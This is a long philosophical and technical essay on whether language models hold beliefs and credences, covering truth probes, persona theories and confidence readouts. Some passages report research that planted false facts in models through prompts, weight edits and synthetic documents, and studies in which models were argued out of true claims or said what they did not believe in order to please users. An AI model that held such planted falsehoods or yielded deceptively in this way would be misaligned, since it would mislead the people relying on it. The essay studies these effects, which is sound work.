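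Researchers have looked for signs of planning in language models by having them play economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. One study found that an earlier version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously played the responder. The model might have had some grasp of the other player's position, or the text from its turn as responder, still present in the conversation, might simply have affected what it wrote as proposer.

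Coding agents provide better evidence. These are programs that let a model edit files, run commands and read the results over many steps. They break a large task into parts, often write a plan and follow it, run tests, and try something else when a test fails. An interpretivist can naturally describe such an agent as believing that the bug is in a certain file and intending to fix it.

Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications. The user supplies the agent's goal. Each session starts without memory of earlier ones, so no stock of beliefs builds up. Raphaël Millière has argued that training gives models shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, with no settled order among competing goals. The complaint about goals seems the weakest, because employees work towards goals that others have set and still have beliefs about the work. The lack of memory limits how long beliefs last, but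 a person with severe amnesia can still believe that it is raining. Millière's point is harder to answer, because an interpretivist needs fairly steady desires, as well as beliefs, to predict what a system will do.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. They credit Murray Shanahan and his colleagues with observing that a slight change in a question can produce very different behaviour. They suggest two replies that deserve more work. The first is that each session may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the agent playing chess on Tuesday may have nothing in common with the one that wrote poetry on Monday. The second is that the model may have a constant goal, such as pleasing users, and its statements vary because it does not always say what it believes.

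Both replies have trouble explaining the Canberra exchange. The answer changed within a single session, so positing a separate agent for each session would not explain the change. A wish to please could explain almost any answer after the fact, unless someone can show independently that the model has that wish and that it still believed the answer was Canberra. Goldstein and Levinstein expect this problem to be easier for representationalists than for interpretivists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model, while the evidence from its behaviour remains thin. They leave the question of belief open.

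### Shanahan's objection and the systems it allows for

Shanahan, an AI researcher, has also argued that a bare language model lacks something more basic than stability, namely the ability people have to tell word sequences that state facts from those that don't. By a bare model he means the network and its weights, without the software that turns it into a chatbot. Such a model treats all text as sequences to continue. In his view, asking it for the capital of Australia amounts to asking which words are likely to come next, given the patterns in a vast body of human text. Knowing that "Canberra" is likely to follow is different from knowing that Canberra is the capital, just as knowing how a nursery rhyme continues is different from knowing any fact the rhyme describes.

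Shanahan's main requirement for having beliefs about the shared world is that the believer can test its views against that world and revise them appropriately in light of the evidence. A person who thinks Burundi lies south of Rwanda can look at a map, ask someone who has been there, or go and see. He thinks a simple chatbot built around a bare model doesn't meet this requirement either, although it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole chatbot has beliefs.

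Some arguments that models only predict words are flawed. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model can only predict tokens because it was trained to predict them. This inference ignores later stages of training, which have other aims, and it treats the training goal as a full description of the result. For example, Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, but it appears to have learned to keep track of the board. Shanahan accepts that training can produce unexpected mechanisms, but he denies that any mechanism inside a bare model could be sensitive to truth, because the model has nothing outside the text to check the text against.

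Goldstein and Levinstein reply that text already connects a model to the world, because cats caused people to write about cats and that writing shaped the model. The connection can also be indirect. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, although the storm does not cause the reading, since a drop in air pressure causes both. A capable enough reader could also form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce the text it receives. These replies are strong against the claim that models cannot represent anything beyond text, since most people outside Australia also know its capital only from reading or hearsay. They are weaker against the demand for checking, because a person who learned about Canberra from a book could still find out whether the book was right, and a bare model could not.

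Shanahan thought the word "belief" would be less misleading for a larger system that consults outside sources and corrects its statements accordingly, or for one that forms hypotheses about images, checks them and then retrains itself to avoid its errors. He remained cautious about robots, because the language model in the example he discussed had learned language from text alone and worked with only a small range of simple instructions.

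The coding agents of 2026 partly meet his requirement. When an agent runs a test, the result depends on what the code does, regardless of what the agent or its user has claimed. An agent that expects its repair to work, sees the test fail and then looks elsewhere for the fault has revised its view in response to something outside the conversation. This is a reason to take seriously the claim that it has beliefs about the code. It does not follow that the same model has beliefs about Canberra when it answers a question about Australia without tools.

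Giving the chatbot a search engine would help only if it used the results properly. The page it found would enter the model as text, just as the user's claim about Sydney did. If the system gave an official government page and a bare assertion the same weight, it would have access to evidence without responding to it as evidence. Shanahan also stresses that people share a world and a long history with other users of language, which no current agent does. Not every kind of belief probably needs this, since a dog can apparently believe there is food in a cupboard.

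Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related argument by the philosopher Grace Helton. She holds that anyone who has a belief is obliged to change it given strong evidence against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what she cannot do. A state that cannot change in response to evidence is therefore not a belief. This seems to rule out beliefs in models, because their weights stay fixed during a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model's internal activity does change, and that models can learn from examples in a prompt. They distinguish beliefs that a person is currently entertaining from those she holds in the background. On Helton's premises, a model could have the first kind in its activity without having the second kind in its weights. That would reverse the usual picture of the Canberra exchange, because the lasting disposition to answer "Canberra" in every new conversation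 would not be a belief, while the short-lived state that the objection altered might be one.

### Whether computers can have credences

Philosophers call a mental state multiply realisable if different kinds of physical thing can have it, much as a clock can keep time with a pendulum, a spring or a quartz crystal because what makes it a clock is the job it does. Hilary Putnam made this idea central to the philosophy of mind in the 1960s. Keeling and Street explain that literal claims about credences in models depend on it, because people have their credences in brains and models would have them in computer hardware. The simplest defence is that a state is a credence because of its functional role, meaning what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states, and that a computation can fill that role. Someone who thinks that only living brains can have beliefs will reject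 this defence, and no experiment on a model's answers would change her mind.

Multiple realisability would establish only that a model could have credences. Finding out whether any model does requires saying what credences are, and Keeling and Street distinguish two conceptions. Mentalists regard them as real inner states that help to cause behaviour. Behaviourists, whose approach is common in economics, regard them as numbers that summarise a pattern of choices. Suppose an agent can have either a ticket that pays a prize if Canberra is the capital or a lottery that pays the same prize with a known probability $q$. Let $p$ be the agent's credence that Canberra is the capital, and $u$ the value it places on each result. If the agent is indifferent between the two, then

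$$p\,u(\text{win}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{lose}) = q\,u(\text{win}) + (1-q)\,u(\text{lose}).$$

Rearranging gives $(p-q)\,[u(\text{win}) - u(\text{lose})] = 0$. As long as the agent prefers winning to losing, $p$ must equal $q$. An agent that is indifferent when the lottery has an 87 per cent chance of paying out therefore has a credence of 0.87, whatever is happening inside it. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to derive credences from preferences without using known odds, if the preferences follow certain consistency rules.

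A behaviourist claim about a model can still be false. A model might pick an 80 per cent lottery over the Canberra ticket, the ticket over a 90 per cent lottery, and the 90 per cent lottery over the 80 per cent one. These preferences are circular, so no credence fits all three choices.

Keeling and Street argue that researchers have the mentalist conception in mind. If researchers meant the behaviourist one, they would support their claims with patterns of choice, but they mostly report models' stated confidence or how often models repeat an answer. Researchers also hope to learn something about how a model works from its confidence, which they could not learn from a summary of its choices. And they compare models with students who give the same exam answer with different degrees of certainty, which suggests they mean the same kind of state in both cases.

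According to Keeling and Street, the best argument that models have credences is that credences might explain what models can do. For example, a model can find its way around a simulated space using commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. Degrees of confidence about where things are would account for this, but so might statistical patterns in language that happen to suit spatial problems. Probes that detect whether a statement is true make the first explanation more plausible. However, a credence is a degree of confidence in a particular claim, not just a mark of true or false, and in 2024 Keeling and Street found no clear evidence that models have internal states of that form. They set aside models' own reports of confidence because training makes models good at imitating how people talk, whether or not they have any confidence to report. For these reasons, they consider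 it plausible but unproven that models have credences.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that bears on the missing degrees of belief. Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from an artificial process whose hidden states affect, partly by chance, which symbols appear. The networks' internal activity came to encode the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, in the arrangement that an ideal calculation predicts. Goldstein and Levinstein treat these probabilities as, in effect, the network's credences. This makes it more plausible that a transformer has credences than the evidence from true-or-false probes did. But when a model is trained on human writing, the hidden process includes the people who wrote it, so some of the model's credences might be about what a writer will say next rather than about Australia.

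### The network, the assistant and the conversation

Even if the Canberra exchange involves a belief, "the model" may be the wrong name for its holder. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) distinguishes the network from the Assistant, the helpful character whose lines the network produces. Marks and his colleagues, who work at Anthropic, acknowledge earlier work on the idea that a chatbot plays a role, including a 2023 paper by Shanahan and colleagues. According to Marks and his colleagues, a network learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, because predicting what people write requires keeping track of what they want and think. Later training refines one of these characters, and users mostly interact with that one.

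A network continuing a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants must track what each character believes. Linda does not know about David's ambition, but the network must use that information to write a plausible ending. It could similarly write a character who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, even if the network contains the information that the capital is Canberra. The presence of that information therefore does not prove that the character the network is currently producing believes Canberra is the capital.

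Marks and colleagues cite a case in which further training on outdated bird names led a model to say that the United States has 38 states. Their explanation is that the training made the model more likely to portray an Assistant from the nineteenth century, for whom 38 would have been correct. If they are right, training can also change a model's answer by changing the Assistant's character, without changing what the network represents about the world. The user's objection about Sydney might likewise produce an Assistant that defers to users while leaving the network's information about Canberra unchanged.

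Marks and colleagues think that attributing beliefs to a network is risky but that attributing them to a character is sensible. However, they also refer to the network's own credence about what sort of character the Assistant is, so they don't entirely avoid attributing beliefs to the network. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. The network might have its own aims and only play the Assistant, or it might have no aims and work more like an operating system that runs a simulated person.

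Attributing a belief to a character does not settle whether anything literally has that belief. A detective in a novel may believe that the butler did it, but no one actually holds that belief. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, finds the comparison with role play incomplete because playing a role normally requires an underlying agent. An actor who plays Hamlet has his own beliefs about Denmark. If the network has no beliefs of its own, it is unclear what is playing the role. The comparison also leaves out the effects that the Assistant's supposed beliefs have outside the story. For example, an AI agent with access to a travel site could book a real flight to the wrong city.

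Shevlin considers two other frameworks. The first treats models as mindless machines and rejects all talk of their mental states. He thinks its supporters are often too quick to conclude that psychological explanation is redundant once a model's mechanism has been described, since one system can be described accurately at several levels. The second treats models as minimal cognitive agents with limited states that resemble beliefs and desires and may vary along several dimensions. It rests on the idea that "belief" and "desire" are shallow concepts, which depend less on how a system works inside than some other psychological concepts do. Under this framework, someone could say that the model in the Canberra exchange has something like a belief about the capital that is well connected to its other answers but easily overturned.

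The remaining candidate for the believer is the single conversation. If each session has its own agent, one copy of ChatGPT can believe that Australia's capital is Canberra while another believes it is Sydney, just as two people can disagree. This fits the fact that a changed answer lasts no longer than the conversation. It also makes it reasonable to look for different requirements of belief in different parts of the system. Goldstein and Levinstein tend to look for representations in the network and for dispositions to act in the chatbot built on it. If we say an objection changed a belief, the best candidate for the believer is probably the whole system as it runs in that conversation, including its weights, its text and any tools. The network produces many characters with conflicting views, and none of them exists apart from the system that generates it.

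### Belief without consciousness

These arguments do not depend on whether models are conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be one. A sleeping woman still believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, although she is not thinking about it. Shevlin notes that psychologists routinely study unconscious attitudes and motives, and explain the behaviour of insects without assuming that insects have experiences. *AI Wellbeing* reports that few theories of belief require any accompanying feeling. Keeling and Street point out that one can consistently hold that the right computation is enough for a credence but not for an experience.

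John Searle held that a state can be genuinely about something only if it is suitably connected to consciousness, so an unconscious model would have no real beliefs. On his view, even perfect evidence about a model's behaviour and internal activity would leave open whether it had beliefs until someone had shown that it was conscious. Uriah Kriegel grounds at least some representation directly in conscious experience. In Schwitzgebel's dispositional theory, a belief is made up of dispositions to feel, as well as to behave and think, in certain ways. For example, a person who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia might feel surprised on reading that it is Sydney. A model with no feelings could have at most the other dispositions.

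## Looking for beliefs inside the network

The usual ways of finding out what people believe do not work well on language models. Bets can reveal a person's credences, but *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that nobody can pay a model, and that it might not care about money even if someone could. But with a model, unlike a person, researchers can record all of the internal activity, alter any part of it, and run the same sentence again with no trace of the first attempt. If a belief is an inner state that represents something as true, as representational theories hold, then a model's internal activity is a sensible place to look for one.

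### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a classifier that sorts sentences into true and false using only a model's internal activity. To build one, a researcher collects sentences with known answers, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lagos is the capital of France". She runs each through the model and records the vector of activations at one layer, usually for the last token, because that vector can contain information from all the earlier tokens. She then trains the classifier on the vectors and their labels, without changing the model's weights. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim she is considering.

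Many probes use logistic regression, which turns the recorded vector $h$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $\hat{p}$ is close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers instead of thousands, and training produced $w = (1.5, -0.5)$ and $b = -0.5$. A sentence with the vector $(2, 1)$ would score 0.88, so the probe would class it as true, and one with the vector $(-1, 1)$ would score 0.08. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, which researchers often call a truth direction.

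The researcher then tests the probe on sentences she kept out of the training set. More sentences about capitals would be an easy test, so she should also try other subjects and sentence forms. For example, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained probes on layer 35 of a Llama model with 200 general-knowledge questions and checked that the probes also worked on other collections of simple statements.

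The labels record what is true, which may differ from what the model believes. If a model wrongly believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would be scored as wrong on that question. Researchers avoid this problem by testing probes on simple facts that a capable model should get right. They can't use the same check for questions such as whether humans have free will or whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct, although Herrmann and Levinstein are particularly interested in what models believe about such questions.

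A more serious problem is that a model may not use the information a probe detects. Li's team had to rule this out for Othello-GPT. Similarly, a detective can tell from the mud on a man's boots where he has been walking, even though the man doesn't use the mud to find his way.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation is accurate if it mostly matches the truth on questions where the model should have true beliefs. They require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. If the model performed just as well with a poor representation of truth, something else would explain its success.

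Coherence means that the probe's readings should obey logic and probability, at least roughly. A claim and its negation should not both come out as likely, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method should also work on sentences joined by "and" or "or". Herrmann and Levinstein don't require perfect coherence, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

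A probe can meet one of these criteria and fail the other. Suppose a probe detects only how strongly two names are associated. It gives 0.95 to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and 0.05 to "Canberra is the capital of Peru", and it gets everything right on a test of such sentences. It also gives 0.95 to "Canberra is not the capital of Australia". The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but these add up to 1.9. If half the test sentences contained "not", the probe's accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

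Some early truth probes failed in much this way. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy for probes trained on statements like "Penguins can fly", but their data contained no statements like "Penguins cannot fly". Levinstein and Herrmann tested the method on negated statements in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025). On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

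They also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that trains a probe without true-or-false labels, relying mainly on a form of coherence, and found it fragile too. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that coherence is easy to satisfy because many properties other than truth have the same logical structure. For example, the claims that are true in a novel where Sydney is the capital of Australia are consistent with one another, so a probe that tracked truth in the novel would be perfectly coherent but wrong about Australia's real capital.

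These results come from the probes and models of a few years ago. Researchers have since trained probes on more varied sentences, and models have grown. In the comments on the blog post *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a researcher reported that probes generalised better in larger models when tested on Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from city locations to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for the researcher's convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them without first working out where to look. They report some weak evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the truth direction could differ even between statements about cities and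 their negations.

The last criterion, use, addresses the detective's problem. The model must use the representation as a believer uses a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If a researcher pushes the activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then chooses the newspaper, it is using the representation as a belief. This kind of use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If a researcher changes the activity for "people" from plural to singular, she knows that the next word should change from "are" to "is". The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict because it depends on what else the model represents and what it is trying to do, since true beliefs help a model both to answer honestly and to deceive.

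### Tests of the criteria on newer models

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the vector that passes from one block to the next, and on individual attention heads, the parts of a block that carry information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering their activity along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as meeting the criterion of use. Coherence was moderate. Training probes on diverse data produced truth directions that held across subjects. The results were particularly encouraging for individual attention heads.

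This is considerably better than the early probes' results, though the criteria are not all equally well supported. Coherence was the early probes' weak point, and it is still only moderate. Training on diverse data also makes uniformity easier to achieve, because it favours a direction that works for all the subjects in the data, but that direction might not work for a subject unlike any of them. A change in behaviour is stronger evidence of use if it is the change that a different belief would produce, such as picking the newspaper instead of the umbrella. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the evidence fits some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, a relatively undemanding version of the idea that a state is a belief because of its functional role. Someone with a more demanding account of belief could accept their measurements and reject the conclusion.

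Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give more detailed evidence on coherence in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They probed 12 models, with between 3 and 72 billion weights, on city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Their probe divided its probability among "true", "false" and "neither", and they counted a sentence as one of the model's beliefs if "true" had the highest probability. They then checked whether the readings for pairs of claims, and for sentences of the form "Given this, that", could all come from one consistent set of probabilities. Exact consistency was uncommon, but the corrections needed were small, with a median between 0.015 and 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the subject.

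Dies and colleagues were mainly interested in how well a belief holds up alongside a model's other beliefs. Suppose a model gives equally strong support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The belief about Oslo is then more fragile, although the two look equally strong on their own. For each belief $P$, they took every other claim $x$ that the model did not reject and calculated

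$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of claims } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of claims } x}$$

where $t$ is the lowest probability of "true" among the sentences they had counted as beliefs. If the model did not reject 200 other claims and the belief about Oslo stayed above the threshold given 150 of them, its stability would be 0.75. Average stability was highest for city locations, where the median model scored 0.88, against 0.71 for medical treatments and 0.74 for definitions.

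The internal measure also predicted behaviour to some extent. Dies and colleagues compared beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 83.3 per cent of the combinations of model and subject. This suggests that the probes detect something about how a model's claims are connected, although their criterion for belief is weak. With three options, "true" can rank highest with a probability just above one third, so some of these beliefs may be claims that the probe rated less than 50 per cent likely to be true. Different models also tended to have the same unusually stable or fragile beliefs, but Dies and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly reflect the sentences or the probing method, which were the same for every model.

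### Planting a false fact

When researchers probe a model on facts it already has right, they can't easily separate what it believes from what is true. Slocum and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models false information and testing how deeply the models believed it. Their 24 false claims varied in plausibility. Some described events after the models' training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to the BRICS group, and others described slightly earlier events. The claims also included subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, and glaring ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

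They tried to plant each claim in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. The first was a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation, the best of 20 that Claude wrote. The second was AlphaEdit, which makes targeted changes to a model's weights. The third was further training on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 generated documents, including mock news articles and textbooks, that took the claim for granted.

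Slocum and colleagues first tested whether the model would apply a claim without being asked about it. For example, after training on the false claim that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, a model might have to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out. Both the instruction and the documents usually led the model to use the planted claim in these tasks, though less often for the glaring errors. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting only one aspect of a claim.

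When challenged, the model often abandoned claims planted by instruction but kept most of those planted by documents, apart from some of the glaring errors. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a passage based on the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one case, Qwen3-32B's reasoning covered both temperatures and described 350°F as the common advice, but its final answer was 450°F.

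However, ordinary truth probes, trained on general knowledge, tended to class the planted claim as true and the original fact as false, whether the claim was planted by instruction or by documents. A truth probe can therefore give the same reading for a claim that the model will defend in an argument and one that it will soon drop. If a probe classed "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true after the user's objection, this alone would not show that the model had changed its mind in any lasting way.

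Slocum and colleagues then used a stricter test. They planted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller Llama model and trained new probes on a mixture of planted and ordinary facts, looking for any direction that separated the false claims from the rest. The probes still distinguished most of the planted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. When the researchers had planted the claims with documents, the exceptions were all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. Even where the probes succeeded, the model may have believed the claim. For example, the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so a probe might have detected their style instead of any doubt about their content.

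They explain the failure of instructions by saying that the model never really believed the claims and "knew" they were false. The model may instead have believed them briefly, then changed its mind when it met a good argument. People do this too, and it is usually right when the belief is false. The claims produced by the documents were deeper in that they were harder to dislodge, but a model that insists on 450°F despite sound objections is responding badly to evidence. Philosophers who think a belief must be open to revision might find the stubborn claim less belief-like in this respect than the one the model gave up.

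The models were also sometimes inconsistent. After training on the inverse cube law, one model used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. People can also apply a formula at work that they would reject on reflection, but it is hard to say which of the model's responses shows what it believes.

### Whether models have core beliefs

People hold some beliefs much more firmly than others. Someone who hears that a friend has moved will update her address book, but she won't stop believing that 2 + 2 = 4 just because she lost an argument about it. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, use the term "core belief" for a commitment on which so much else depends that giving it up would force changes across a person's whole view of the world. They expected a core belief to survive social pressure and general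 scepticism, even if its holder could not answer every challenge.

The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Each model had to defend five well-known truths against claims that the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, and 2 + 2 = 5. The researchers appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model trained on data cannot really know anything, and used the model's earlier concessions against it, but offered no specific evidence for the claims. All the older models gave in, typically after three to eight turns. Some newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship but gave in to philosophical arguments about whether they could know anything.

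The result may be less damaging than it sounds, because the scoring makes failure easy. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way on a claim if it did so in any of five conversations. If the conversations were independent, a model with a one-in-five chance of giving way in each would fail about 67 per cent of the time. They also counted suspending judgement as giving way, but a philosophy student who is losing an argument about scepticism may say she can't be certain the Earth is round and still act as if it is. Some of the prompts told the model to state the falsehood plainly as "our shared ground", so a model that complied may have been playing along. Sokol and colleagues tried to exclude openly hypothetical answers, but they accept that they could not detect pretence when the model didn't signal it.

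Sokol and colleagues describe their procedure in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one, they adapted their challenges to the model's replies and stopped once it gave way. In the other, every model went through the same 20 turns. They did not test people or less important beliefs for comparison, so the study cannot show that models defend claims about the shape of the Earth less than people do, or no more than they defend a trivial fact. It does show that these models could be talked into withdrawing statements they had at first defended firmly. The researchers conclude only that the five commitments did not behave like core beliefs under these conditions. The models could still have had ordinary beliefs about all five, since most of what people believe isn't core either.

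### From a belief-like state to a belief

Even if a state met all four criteria, it would take a further argument to show that it is a belief. According to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, researchers commonly list the functions that belief has in ordinary psychology, look for an internal state that performs them, and conclude that the model has the belief. That conclusion depends on which functions they list. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that belief has a special standard of correctness, because a false belief is defective in a way that a false supposition is not. A state that tracked what people tend to write would be working properly when it led a model to continue a flat-Earth pamphlet with more falsehoods. Accuracy on well-known facts cannot distinguish such a state from a belief, because what people write about those facts is mostly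 true.

Behaviour can help to show whether a probe has found a belief or only a record of what people write. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* looked for a single underlying belief state in decisions that included screening patients for kidney disease and playing Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. If a probe's reading also predicted decisions like these, and altering the activity it reads changed them in the appropriate way, it would be hard to argue that the probe had found only such a record.

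For plain facts, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the tests make it reasonable to say that some large models have a belief-like state. The state carries information about what is true, affects what the model writes and is roughly consistent with the model's other such states. The case is weaker for disputed questions, where nobody can check the probes, and for claims that are new to the model in a prompt. The four criteria also don't cover change over time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs need to be stable within a conversation, and Sokol and colleagues suggest probing models at the moment they concede. In the Canberra exchange, a researcher could read the probe before and after the objection, then ask the model to plan a visit to the Australian parliament. If the reading for Canberra stayed high, the plan sent the visitor to Canberra, and altering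 the activity the probe reads changed the destination, she would have good reason to say that the model had conceded the point while still representing Canberra as the capital.

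## How a model's confidence is measured

A truth probe sorts claims into true and false, but saying that a model became less sure that Canberra is Australia's capital describes a degree of confidence. Researchers usually estimate that degree from the model's outputs by asking it how sure it is, checking how consistently it answers, or looking at the probabilities it gives to tokens. Keeling and Street argue that even if models have credences, all three methods may fail to track them, so scientists' claims about those credences may generally be false.

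### The three readouts

To get a stated confidence, a researcher shows the model a question, usually with its earlier answer, and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. The model replies with text such as "75%". Some researchers offer words instead of numbers. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten options, from "No chance" (0 to 10 per cent) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100 per cent). The method assumes that the model writes "75%" because its confidence is about 75 per cent. Keeling and Street object that chance affects this report as it affects any generated text, so the same model might state 60 per cent on one try and 90 on the next.

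Researchers can remove this randomness by averaging over the numbers the model might have written. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how to do this using the probabilities of the first digit after "0.", with each digit counted as the middle of its range. If the model gives a probability of 0.7 to the digit 9 and 0.3 to the digit 6, its average stated confidence is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65, or 0.86. The average is steadier than a single stated number, but using it still assumes that the model's statements reflect its confidence.

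A researcher measures agreement by asking the model the same question in separate conversations, as in the earlier example of asking 100 times who directed *Fight Club*. She takes the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. To count the answers, she must decide which ones mean the same thing, such as "Fincher" and "David Fincher".

Settings outside the model can change the result. One common setting, top-p, limits the random draw to the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. In the toy example where Canberra had a probability of 86.7 per cent, a threshold of 80 per cent would leave only Canberra, and the model would appear completely certain. Keeling and Street recommend keeping every token in the draw and using a temperature of 1. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why a model's credence should show up in the frequency of its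 answers. People's credences often don't, since someone who is 70 per cent sure that the capital is Canberra gives that answer every time, rather than saying Sydney three times out of ten.

To measure confidence by token probability, researchers ask the model whether a claim is true and record the probability of a token such as "True". Alternatively, they record the probability of the model's own answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This makes long answers look improbable. If an answer has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, its probability is about 0.000014. Some researchers therefore correct for length, which brings the figure back to 0.8. Both methods rest on the assumption that the probability of some words can stand in for confidence in a claim.

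### From token probabilities to a credence

Keeling and Street look for a "bridge principle", a rule that would turn token probabilities into a credence. Suppose a researcher asks a model "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", and the probabilities for the next token are 0.60 for "Yes", 0.10 for "yes", 0.10 for "No", 0.12 for "probably" and 0.08 for everything else. Keeling and Street consider three principles, which give different credences in the claim that Fincher directed the film:

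| Principle | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: the probability of "Yes" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Additive: the total for all ways of saying yes | 0.60 + 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Normalised: the total for yes, divided by the total for yes and no | 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10) | 0.875 |

The simple principle leaves out lowercase "yes", although it means the same as "Yes". The additive principle includes it, but then the model's credence that Fincher directed the film is 0.70 and its credence that he did not is 0.10, which add up to only 0.80. Some of the missing probability belongs to tokens such as "triangle", which don't answer the question. The normalised principle compares only the tokens that mean yes or no.

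It also sets aside "probably", which is more probable here than "No". Unlike "triangle", "probably" expresses an attitude to the claim, so a principle that selects tokens for their meaning should take it into account. Counting "probably" as a full yes would raise the credence to 0.82 / 0.92, or 0.891. Counting it as half a yes would lower it to 0.826. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to choose, because the model's attitude now has two scales, the token's probability and the degree of confidence the word expresses. A researcher could assign each hedging word a number, but people disagree about what these words mean. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people asked to put a number on "possible" split between figures near zero and near 50 per cent.

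Another problem is that a model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", although the two questions mean the same thing. Any principle that relies on a single wording needs a reason for choosing that wording. Averaging over many wordings might help, but Keeling and Street think this would also need justifying.

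Temperature matters too. Suppose a model has only two options, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1, so the odds are nine to one. At temperature $T$ the probability of the more likely option is

$$p_T = \frac{9^{1/T}}{1 + 9^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 3.3, the odds shrink to about 1.95 to one and the probability falls to 0.66. Presumably, changing the temperature doesn't change the model's credence. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 is the least arbitrary choice, because developers typically use it in training. Researchers who want accurate forecasts often choose a different temperature. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, fitted the temperature on separate questions before comparing token probabilities with other readouts. This adjustment makes the probabilities easier to compare with a model's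 accuracy, but it weakens the claim that they are the model's own.

### Credence as a balance of assent and dissent

*Are language models rational?*, by the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists, defends a definition of credence based on token probabilities. Its central idea, the "Minimal Assent Connection", is that a model assents to a claim if it gives a high enough probability to "yes" after the question "Is it the case that…?". The model's credence in a claim $p$ is then

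$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

where $as(p)$ is the total probability of every reply that assents, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", and $ds(p)$ is the total for every reply that dissents. With the *Fight Club* numbers this gives 0.875, the same as the normalised principle. Hofweber and his colleagues also allow a shortcut that counts only "yes" and "no". If we treat the capitalised tokens as the standard ones, the shortcut gives 0.60 / 0.70, or 0.857.

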